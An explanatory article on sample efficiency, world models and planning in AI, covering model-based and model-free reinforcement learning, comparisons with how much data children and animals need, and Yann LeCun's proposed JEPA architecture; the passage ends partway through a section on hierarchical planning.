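# Sample-efficient learning and planning in AI architectures beyond language models

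## What do sample efficiency, world models and planning mean?

Sample efficiency is how well a learning system performs for a given amount of data or interaction. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Planning means choosing what to do by predicting the results of possible actions before taking any of them. Researchers often study sample efficiency and planning together because a machine that can predict consequences may catch some of its mistakes using only computing time. It would then make fewer mistakes in the world, where each one uses up a trial and perhaps breaks a robot.

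Much of the current interest in such systems is a reaction to language models, the networks behind chatbots. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), argues that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and struggle to plan over long stretches. It points to organisations now investing in an alternative, including Google DeepMind, the chip maker NVIDIA, and Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. LeCun's 2022 position paper proposed a design for intelligent machines with a world model at its centre. Whether language models have these shortcomings is disputed, and the survey's two examples, GPT-4 and o1, are now several generations old.

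### Three budgets

A system can be efficient in its use of three resources, but claims of fast learning often cover only one. The first is the data used in pretraining, the general training done before a particular task is set. The second is the interactions or examples the system needs to learn a new task, such as games played or objects grasped. The third is computation, both during training and when the system makes a decision.

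A language model is pretrained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, but can then need very little data for a new task. Given three lines in a made-up format, it will often produce a correct fourth with no further training. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (about 1990), used extra computation to reduce the number of real moves a simple agent needed to learn a maze of 6 by 9 squares. For every real move, the agent made 100 imaginary ones in a world model that it was learning as it went, and by its fourth trip it had generally found the shortest route. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did nearly the opposite in a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 runs of random driving before training any part of their agent, and then needed less than an hour on one graphics processor to train each of the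 two networks in its world model.

It is easy to compare learners across different budgets without noticing. Suppose a robot arm masters a new object in ten attempts, after its networks have processed a huge collection of video, and a child also takes ten attempts. The two are equal in interaction on that task, but not necessarily in pretraining or computation. The unit also matters within a single budget. A trial in Sutton's maze is a trip from start to goal, which can take 14 moves or several hundred, so counting trials can rank two learners differently from counting moves.

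### States, actions, rewards and models

In reinforcement learning, an agent (whatever makes the decisions) uses rewards to learn which actions to take. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state sₜ, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ (a single number, often zero) and arrives in the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. With a good policy, the agent collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which can mean passing up a small reward now.

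A world model takes the present state and action and returns a prediction of the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses exactly this form. When the outcome is partly random, the model predicts a probability distribution over next states, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), instead of a single next state. Zidan and colleagues have the model predict the next observation and the reward as well. An agent needs the reward for planning because it cannot rank possible futures without some measure of how good they are. An observation may not reveal the full state. For example, a camera pointed at a closed drawer does not show what is inside, so the agent has to infer the state from everything it has seen and done so far.

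A rollout is a sequence of states predicted by repeatedly feeding the model its own prediction as the next input. An agent can plan by comparing the rollouts of several courses of action and choosing the best course. The number of steps it considers is its planning horizon. Errors in one prediction carry into the next, so a model that is accurate over one step may be useless over fifty.

Reinforcement learning is called model-based if it uses a learned world model and model-free if it doesn't. A model-free agent learns directly from experience either a policy or values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Neither includes a prediction of where an action leads. An agent that has a model need not plan with it. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, for example, steered by applying a single linear formula to its encoder's output and its predictive network's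 internal state, without any rollouts while it drove.

### A maze in which the food moves

A small maze illustrates the difference. From a junction, three moves left lead to one box and three moves right lead to another. The left box holds food worth a reward of 1. A model-free learner keeps a value for every move. After each move, it replaces that move's value with the reward received plus 0.9 times the best value available from the next position. The factor of 0.9 discounts delayed rewards. At the junction, the learner takes the turn with the higher value, or chooses at random if the two are equal.

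After enough practice, the three moves on the left have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the three on the right all have a value of 0. The experimenter then moves the food to the right-hand box.

| Trial | Turn taken | Values of the three left moves | Values of the three right moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | – | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | left | 0.81, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | left | 0.81, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
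| 3 | left | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | right | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | right | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 6 | right | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

Information about what each box contains moves back only one move per trial. The learner therefore needs six trials at best, if the coin comes up "right" on trials 4, 5 and 6, and nine on average. With corridors of ten moves it would need at least twenty. Sutton observed the same pattern in his larger maze, where each trial without planning added a single step to the policy.

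The number of trials needed depends on the learning rule. A rule that passes the outcome back along the whole path at the end of a trial could need only two trials here, one to abandon the left turn and one to learn to take the right. A rule that shifts each value only part of the way, as rules for noisy problems must, would never bring the value of the left turn to zero, and the learner would enter the right corridor only if it sometimes turned at random. Under any of these rules, the learner has to walk the corridors again before its choice at the junction changes.

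An agent with a map stores which move leads where and, separately, what each box holds. If the experimenter carries both agents to the two boxes and lets them look inside, the model-free learner has made no move, so none of its values change, and it still turns left on the next trial. The agent with the map updates its entries for the two boxes and calculates that the right turn is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 and the left turn is worth 0. It then turns right on the next trial, having relearned the task without any new trials.

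Without that look inside the boxes, the agent with the map has a smaller advantage. It would walk to the empty box once and then have to search for the food, as an agent without a map would. The map saves it from relearning routes, but it still needs information that the world has changed. The map can also be wrong. If the experimenter had bricked up the right-hand corridor, the agent would still have planned a route through it.

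### From pixels to embeddings

In the maze, the agent is given its state directly. A camera instead produces a large grid of pixels, most of them irrelevant, and predicting the next grid pixel by pixel is hard. Many systems therefore begin with an encoder, a network that turns an input such as a video frame into a short list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. An encoder's latent space is the set of all embeddings it can produce. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reduced each frame of the racing game to 32 numbers. A second network, the predictor, estimated the next 32 numbers from the current 32, the action and a memory of earlier steps.

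Both networks were trained by self-supervised learning, in which the targets come from the data, so nobody has to label it. The encoder's target was the frame itself, which a companion network had to rebuild from the 32 numbers. The predictor's target was the embedding of the next frame. Only the controller, which chose the actions, had access to the reward. It had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with more than four million in the network that compressed the frames. Self-supervised learning is attractive for sample efficiency because rewards are rare, whereas every recorded frame contains something to learn from. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify which details will matter for the task.

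Language models also start with self-supervised learning. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a large network to predict each token from the ones before it. They then adjust the network with examples of good replies and with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from people's ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. The network's weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step, often producing a long stretch of written working before the answer. Anything the model learns from examples in the prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless another program stores it.

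### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a world model predates AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works through models. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. His argument was largely that models are cheaper and easier to test than the real thing. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank instead of a ship, and an engineer can reject a weak bridge in thought without sending a train over it. A model did not have to look like its object. Kelvin's tide predictor, one of Craik's examples, is a set of pulleys on levers whose combined motion follows the height of the tide. Craik also warned that every working model must fail in some respect because it differs from the thing it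 imitates.

Around 1990, several people built learning machines this way. Sutton's maze agent was one of a family of designs he called Dyna, which learn from both real and imagined experience. In papers from 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Zidan and colleagues recount that he gave a controller an additional module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) used one network to propose a plan, then improved the plan step by step through a chain of learned world models. They tested this method on a robotics application and a pole-balancing task.

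Sutton's paper and the one from Thrun's group both use the term "world model", and Sutton cites results on the idea going back to 1981, so it would be rash to credit a single inventor. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with larger networks and raw images as input, and they trace their design to Schmidhuber's 1990 papers. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) dates the concept to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper, which is nearly three decades too late.

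### What counts as a world model now

The term has since spread, and it has no agreed definition. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats predicting the next scene in a video as the core task. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes two other usages. NVIDIA applies the term to systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate video of it, while Danijar Hafner and his co-workers, who built a well-known series of model-based agents, treat prediction from actions as the core and prefer to predict embeddings. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) counts a model that generates plausible video as a world model only if its output serves control, planning, simulation or a similar purpose. Most of the models that survey focuses on are still video generators.

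Wang and colleagues sort the field by the space in which a model predicts, which can be a compact latent state, the pixels or tokens of a video, or an embedding that the model never turns back into an image. Of the 163 papers in their collection that built a system, only 5 used the embedding approach, though the collection deliberately favours generative work. Only 6 of the 163 let another program query an object's state or a physical quantity while the model runs. This is a problem for planning because a planner needs a way to score predicted futures, and a good-looking video doesn't provide a score by itself.

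Some researchers claim that a language model forms an internal representation, in its activations, of the situations its training text describes, and they also call this a world model. A network could have such a representation without ever using it to predict the result of an action, so the plainer term "internal representation" avoids some confusion.

From here on, as in the maze example, "world model" means a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. A generative world model can produce the predicted observation itself, as a video generator does when its output depends on an agent's actions. A system that only turns a caption into a convincing clip is a video generator but not a world model.

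## How much experience do people and animals need?

People who say machines learn slowly are usually comparing them with humans or animals. A child learns to talk without vast amounts of text from the internet, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The numbers in such comparisons are often based on different amounts of experience. A better experiment gives a machine the same data as a child or an animal and then gives both the same test. In these experiments so far, machines have done worse with language than with vision.

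### Words heard and words read

*The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* reports that recorders in the homes of 88 infants picked up an average of 15,152 adult words in 12 hours, with a range of 2,720 to 37,599. If every day were like that one, the infants would hear between 1 and 14 million words a year, and about 5.5 million on average. *Growing Up in a Digital World* found a similar average of 17,267 words a day for 84 children.

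*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear at most about 60 million words by the age of five, and about 6 million if they grow up with little talk around them. A 20-year-old who reads a lot might reach 400 million. GPT-3, one of the language models in Frank's comparison, was trained on about 500 billion tokens. Training sets have grown since, and in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun gave a typical size of 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words. That is about 330,000 times Frank's upper bound for a five-year-old and 50,000 times the total for the well-read 20-year-old.

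Children learn language from very different amounts of speech. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) studied Tseltal infants, whom adults seldom address directly. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing. The amount of speech children hear still seems to matter. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (2023) found, in data from 12 countries, that children who heard more adult talk produced more speech, though talkative children may also prompt adults to talk more.

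A ratio of 330,000 is a poor measure of learning ability, because the language model has also learned law, chemistry and programming, which no five-year-old knows. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes that difference by limiting models to roughly the amount of language a child receives. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture of transcribed conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and other simple text. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

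Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the majority answer from a group of adults scores 96%. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. It won the 2024 round, which set no limit on how many times a model could go through its data, but the rules now allow only ten passes. On 6 May 2026, partway through the fourth round, the best English score on the leaderboard for 100 million words was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

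Much larger training sets improve this score surprisingly little. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on BLiMP to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Everyday grammar evidently doesn't need that much text. Rarer constructions are harder to learn. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions that linguists cite as too scarce in children's input to learn by statistics alone. Bazin and colleagues report that such models hardly beat chance at forming questions with any training set under 100 million words. Children reach adult-like syntax by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words once.

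Small models are even weaker on meaning. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on 2.8 million tokens of speech recorded by children's head cameras in 20 families. The best model reached 67% on a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, but all of them scored at chance on everyday knowledge of the world. This is unsurprising, since a child learns what a cup does by using it rather than from transcripts.

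The BabyLM organisers also concluded that their data limits are too tight for a model to learn robustly from examples in its prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A language model's ability to learn a new task from three examples may therefore depend on more pretraining text than anyone hears in a lifetime. Frank points out that a child with a tiny fraction of that input can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

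Frank offers three explanations for the gap, which may all be partly true: what children inherit from evolution, what they learn through their senses, and their conversations with people who respond to them. Entries to the BabyLM competition have tested crude versions of the last two. In 2024, no entry that used images beat the organisers' own baselines, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. The organisers partly blame the ready-made image features they supplied. Training with feedback from a larger "teacher" model has so far worked less well than training on plain text. These results count only weakly against Frank's explanations, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees and hears at home with a parent.

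### One child's view and one chick's view

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a head camera that a boy called Sam wore on and off from the age of 6 months to 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking time. They included over 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. One encoder processed the frames and another processed the words. Training moved the embedding of each frame closer to that of the words spoken at that moment, and moved the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart.

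To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, only one of which matched. It chose correctly about 62% of the time on frames from Sam's video, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. On photographs of objects against a plain background, which looked quite unlike Sam's home, the network trained on Sam's video scored only about 35%. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways.

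*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with three children and seven times as much data, and the networks again learned to match words with objects. So a general learning method can learn many nouns from one child's experience, without a mechanism built specifically for words. But the networks learned from typed transcripts, in which someone had already split the speech into words. Nouns are also the easiest part of the vocabulary. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), which extends the method to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, notes that learning verbs probably depends much more on the surrounding language than learning nouns does.

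Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a child. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes an experiment in which chicks were hatched in darkness and each raised alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. Chicks grow attached to the first object they see, so the researchers showed each chick its object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one, and scored a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own. The chicks recognised their object from the new angles.

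The researchers next built the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what an animal would see as it moved around inside. They trained vision transformers (a common type of image network) on those recordings alone, using the fact that frames close together in time usually show the same thing. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. This undercuts a contrast that *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) draws between machines that need up to millions of labelled images and chicks that need a single object. A chick that looks at one object for a week sees an enormous number of images of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to train a small classifier on labelled images to read out the networks' answers, while the chicks had no labels.

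### Learning a game in minutes

The best-known comparison of how much interaction people and AI agents need comes from Atari video games. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded people's scores as they learned several of these games. People played well within minutes, whereas the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. Some later agents need only about two hours, the limit set by the Atari 100k benchmark.

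People don't start such a game from nothing, though. They recognise a ladder, expect to fall off a ledge and assume that a key opens something. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps by redrawing a simple platform game to remove familiar cues, for example by replacing recognisable objects with meaningless patterns, while leaving the rules unchanged. Removing some kinds of cue raised the time people needed from about 2 minutes to over 20. Much of the human advantage in these games therefore comes from knowledge gained elsewhere. But even the slowed players were quick by the standards of the 2017 agents, so prior knowledge of how objects look may not fully explain the advantage.

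### Rats, mice and maps

The idea that animals learn a map before they have any use for it goes back to Edward Tolman. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day and improved steadily. Another group found none for ten days and improved little, then found food on the eleventh. The next day, it made about as few errors as the group fed every day. Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering, much as the agent with a map did in the earlier example, and only needed to find out where the food was.

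The rats could have shown latent learning without simulating routes step by step. An animal could store, for each place, how often it visits every other place soon afterwards. Multiplying those frequencies by the rewards gives each place a value as soon as food appears. Peter Dayan described this scheme, the successor representation, in 1993. It adapts quickly when the food moves but badly when somebody blocks a corridor, because the stored frequencies reflect the old layout. Experiments that change only the reward can't distinguish the successor representation from planning.

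In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put mice in a maze whose corridor forked six times, giving 64 dead ends. One had a water spout. Thirsty mice learned to run straight to it after about ten rewards, roughly a thousand times faster than mice learn the simple two-way choices common in laboratory experiments. Many improved abruptly from one minute to the next.

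Besides the ten rewards, the mice had many other interactions to learn from. They made about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, almost all of them unrewarded, and could learn about the layout from every one. The researchers also found that simple local rules for turning explained most of the exploration, with no need for a memory of every place visited. The experiment is good evidence that animals use rewards very efficiently, but weaker evidence that they need little experience.

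Brain recordings give more direct evidence of planning. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, some cells fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the maze, as if the rat were running it at many times normal speed. Neuroscientists call this replay. *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) found that when rats were about to set off for a known goal, the sequences tended to run from the rat's position towards that goal. The sequences predicted the path the rat then took, even when it had never made that particular trip.

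Such a sequence looks a lot like a rollout, but other results don't fit that reading well. Some sequences run backwards from where the animal has just been. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021), Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues recorded rats just before they chose an arm of a maze. The content of replay did not predict the choice. Replay favoured places where the rat had found reward before and places it had not visited lately, which suggests that replay maintains memories. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues showed in *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory* (2012) that interrupting the brain events that accompany replay makes rats worse at choosing from memory, but this would be expected whether replay serves planning or maintains memories. Replay may also improve a rat's value estimates, as imaginary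 moves did for Sutton's maze agent, which made those moves between real ones and did not use them to pick its next move.

### How far ahead people plan

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far ahead people plan in a board game where two players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. The game is simple enough to model and hard enough that players benefit from looking well ahead. The researchers wrote a program that searches through possible continuations, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, as a person might. They then adjusted the program until its moves resembled those of a given player. They defined planning depth as the typical length of the line of play the program followed.

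Better players planned deeper, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The program also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which makes it more plausible that they were thinking in a similar way. But the depth was measured in the fitted program, and a different search method might reproduce the same moves with a different depth. The measure is more reliable for comparing players than for estimating how many moves ahead people can see.

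### Is a four-year-old ahead on bytes?

LeCun rejects the starting point of the word counts. In his view, a child's main source of data is sight, and by that measure the child isn't short of data at all. He assumes 16,000 waking hours in the first four years and 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying about 1 byte a second each:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

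For the language model, he multiplies 30 trillion tokens by 3 bytes each and gets 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By his estimate, the child receives about 30% more data.

An earlier estimate gave the child a much larger lead. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than the model. Two years later, the estimate for the child was ten times smaller and the figure for the model was more than four times larger. Because these changes reduced the ratio from 50 to 1.3, the comparison only supports the claim that the two totals are roughly similar.

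Even that assumes bytes are the right unit, and they probably aren't. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so video compresses far more than text. An hour of high-definition video takes up more than 600 gigabytes in raw form but only two or three when compressed for streaming, whereas ordinary compression shrinks English text by a factor of three or four. The retina already removes some of the redundancy in vision by reducing the signals of more than 100 million light-sensitive cells to about a million fibres per eye, so it is hard to estimate how much remains. LeCun's own preferred designs are also meant to ignore unpredictable and irrelevant detail, which includes much of what his estimate counts.

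Self-supervised learning depends on redundancy, however, because a network can only predict one part of the data from another if the two are related. Pure static can't be compressed, but it contains nothing to learn. The important quantity is the amount of usable structure in a stream, and nobody has a good way to measure that for a child.

*The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour, from typing to playing Tetris, conveys only about 10 bits a second, or about 72 megabytes over 16,000 hours. This measures what people do rather than what they could learn from, but it shows how much the total can depend on what is counted. Children born blind are a more serious problem for LeCun's estimate, because they receive none of the visual data it counts and still learn to talk, reason and plan. Touch, hearing and movement must supply enough to learn from,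 at far lower data rates than LeCun assigns to sight.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common reply to these comparisons is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a language model's pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. On that view, people aren't especially efficient learners, and most of the learning happened before they were born.

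Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, showed that animals can't literally inherit their brains' connection weights, because the genome is too small to store them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and the list doesn't include the strengths of the connections.

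Zador thinks much of animal behaviour is innate; a colt, for example, walks within hours of birth. He argues that the genome must hold compact rules for growing a brain, and that this bottleneck favours general solutions over memorised ones. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed version could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training.

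A weaker version of the evolutionary reply still holds. Evolution may have supplied a good learning method, useful drives and some expectations about objects and other animals. It can't have supplied English vocabulary or the rules of an Atari game, which are far too recent. The claim that people learn more efficiently than machines has the most support in language, where models trained on as many words as a child hears still fail on questions that five-year-olds form easily. The chick experiments give the claim much less support in vision, where a general-purpose network did well with no evolutionary past.

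LeCun's favourite example is the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. The teenager's earlier experience can explain most of that speed without evolution. At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, the teenager has been looking at the world for 68,000 hours, or 3,400 for every hour at the wheel, including time spent crossing roads, riding a bicycle and watching a parent drive. The teenager does need only 20 hours of interaction with the new task. A matching test would let a machine watch an enormous amount of video and then give it 20 hours of practice, which is close to how LeCun wants machines to learn.

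## What architecture does Yann LeCun propose?

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) sketches a complete design for a machine that learns mostly by watching and acts by planning. The paper reports no experiments. He writes that almost all of its ideas come from others and that his contribution is mainly combining them.

### Six modules

The design has six modules. Perception is an encoder that turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts future states. The cost module converts any state, real or predicted, into a single number that LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort". The actor searches for actions that keep this number low. Short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task, for example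 by tuning perception to pick out one item in a cluttered drawer.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a function that the designers fix in advance. For a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low, when a joint is under too much force or when somebody nearby is in pain. TC is the trainable critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the old state. For example, the critic can learn that having a half-full battery far from the charger tends to lead to a high intrinsic cost. The agent then doesn't need to use the world model to simulate every step until the battery runs out.

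A cost is a negative reward, so this resembles the reinforcement learning described earlier. But in most reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment, and the agent has to act to find out what it is. LeCun's agent computes the cost itself, so it can score a state it has only predicted.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not change through learning, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. However, both parts of the cost are sums of simpler terms whose weights the configurator sets. An agent that could set a drive's weight to zero would effectively remove that drive. He acknowledges that elaborate adjustment could make the basic drives hard to control, and suggests putting most of the flexibility in the critic.

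He also gives the agent only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. When carrying a tray, the agent could then use what it learned about friction from driving. The disadvantage is that the agent can only think through one task at a time.

### One decision made in two ways

Suppose the agent is driving at 80 km/h towards a bend that a car can take comfortably at 50. In the reactive mode, which LeCun calls Mode-1, perception produces a state s[0] and a policy network immediately returns an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), such as moderate pressure on the brake. The agent chooses without using the world model or the cost. This is quick, and it works if the policy has already learned to handle such bends. If it hasn't, the agent has to try slightly different actions on the road and see what happens, which LeCun says is slow and potentially dangerous.

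In the deliberate mode, Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then repeatedly changes the proposal to reduce the total until it finds no further improvement. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, observes its surroundings again and makes a new plan. Engineers have long used this procedure, called model predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

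The search can be efficient because every module is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in the module's input would alter its output. The actor chains these calculations together to get the gradient, which measures how a small change in each planned action would affect the total cost.

A toy version has a single action, b, which is the speed in km/h that the car loses before the bend. The cost is (30 − b)² for entering too fast, plus 10b for lost time. With no braking, the cost is 900 and the slope is −50, so losing one more km/h would reduce the cost by about 50. If the actor starts at 0 and each round moves b against the slope by a quarter of the slope's size, its proposals are 0, 12.5, 18.75 and 21.9, and they approach 25, where the cost is 275. The car then enters the bend at 55 km/h rather than 50 because the cost includes lost time.

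The world model can be wrong. For example, one trained only on dry roads could lead the system to brake the same way on ice. Gradient-based search also works poorly when small changes in an action have abrupt effects, as when a car must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. The paper lists other search methods for such cases but does not choose among them.

Mode-2 takes a lot of computation because each decision requires many runs of the world model. LeCun therefore proposes training the policy network to imitate the plans that Mode-2 finds. A skill that at first needed planning would become automatic, much as an experienced driver no longer has to think through each bend. The policy network could also supply a good starting plan when the agent does need Mode-2.

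### Energy instead of probability

In the toy example, each action had one outcome, but real futures are uncertain. LeCun handles this with a quantity he calls energy. An energy function F(x, y) takes an observation, x, and a possible continuation, y, and returns a low number if they fit together and a high one if they don't. If x is a video of a ball rolling behind a sofa, a clip of the ball coming out the other side should have low energy, and a clip of a cat coming out instead should have higher energy. LeCun also uses "energy" for the agent's cost, which measures how bad a state is for the agent, not how plausible the state is.

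Energies don't have to add up to anything and only have to be lower for continuations that fit than for those that don't. If the model gave every possible future a probability instead, the probabilities would have to add up to 1. A language model can manage this because it chooses the next token from a finite list. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no computer can go through them all to make the total come to 1.

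This argument is weaker against generators that produce plausible samples without calculating a probability for every possible picture. LeCun's separate objection to those is that a generative model has to account for every detail of a video, including details like carpet texture and ripples on a pond that nobody can predict accurately for long and that rarely matter for a decision.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns x into an embedding sₓ, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from sₓ, and the energy is the size of its error. The encoders can leave out details such as the carpet and the ripples, so that many videos differing only in those details have the same embedding and energy.

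### Several possible futures

Some uncertainty does matter. A car approaches a fork in the road and may go either way, and a following driver needs to consider both. For this, LeCun gives the predictor an extra input z, called a latent variable, which stands for whatever the observations don't reveal. The energy is the error D under the value of z that fits best:

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

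Suppose the embedding is the car's sideways position after the fork, −10 metres on the left branch and +10 on the right, and cars take each branch equally often. A predictor without z, trained to minimise its squared error, will predict the average, 0, which is on the grass between the two roads. It would therefore give an energy of 0 to a car on the grass, which never happens, and an energy of 100 to a car on either road.

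With z, the predictor can return −10 for "left" and +10 for "right". If the car ends up at −9, the squared errors are 1 and 361. The energy is the smaller error, 1, so the system infers that the car went left. A car at +9 would also have an energy of 1, while a car on the grass would have an energy of 100.

The latent variable z must carry very little information. If z could encode the whole future, the predictor could ignore x and copy z, and every future would have zero energy. LeCun suggests, for example, allowing z only a few values or adding noise to it. The main difficulty in training a JEPA is representation collapse, a separate problem in the encoders.

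An agent that is planning can't infer z from the future, which hasn't happened yet. It has to test each plan against several values of z and estimate how likely each one is, because an unlikely crash and a likely delay call for different responses. The energies alone don't give those probabilities. LeCun proposes drawing values of z from a probability distribution and choosing actions with a low average cost, or with a low average cost and little variation. He therefore uses probabilities, but over values of z, such as left or right, instead of over every possible video. He gets them from the same penalty that limits z during training, and their accuracy can't be known without experiments.

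The number of possible futures also grows quickly. If z can take two values at each step, 20 steps give more than a million futures, so the agent would have to ignore most of them.

### From a New York office to Paris

LeCun proposes a hierarchical JEPA, a stack of JEPAs that work at different time scales, because no planner could choose every muscle movement of a ten-hour journey in advance. The lowest JEPA predicts detailed states a short way ahead. Each one above it takes the embeddings from the one below, discards more detail and predicts further ahead. For example, a driver can estimate roughly when the car will arrive without knowing where on the road it will be in 20 minutes.

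The paper's own example is commuting to work. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun used a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. With rough times and a bottom level filled in, the plan could look like this:

| Time ahead | Cost to reduce | Plan | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten hours | distance to Paris | get to the airport, catch a plane | which airline has seats |
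| one hour | distance to the airport | go down to the street, take a taxi | traffic |
| one minute | distance to the street | stand up, walk to the door, open it | who is in the corridor |

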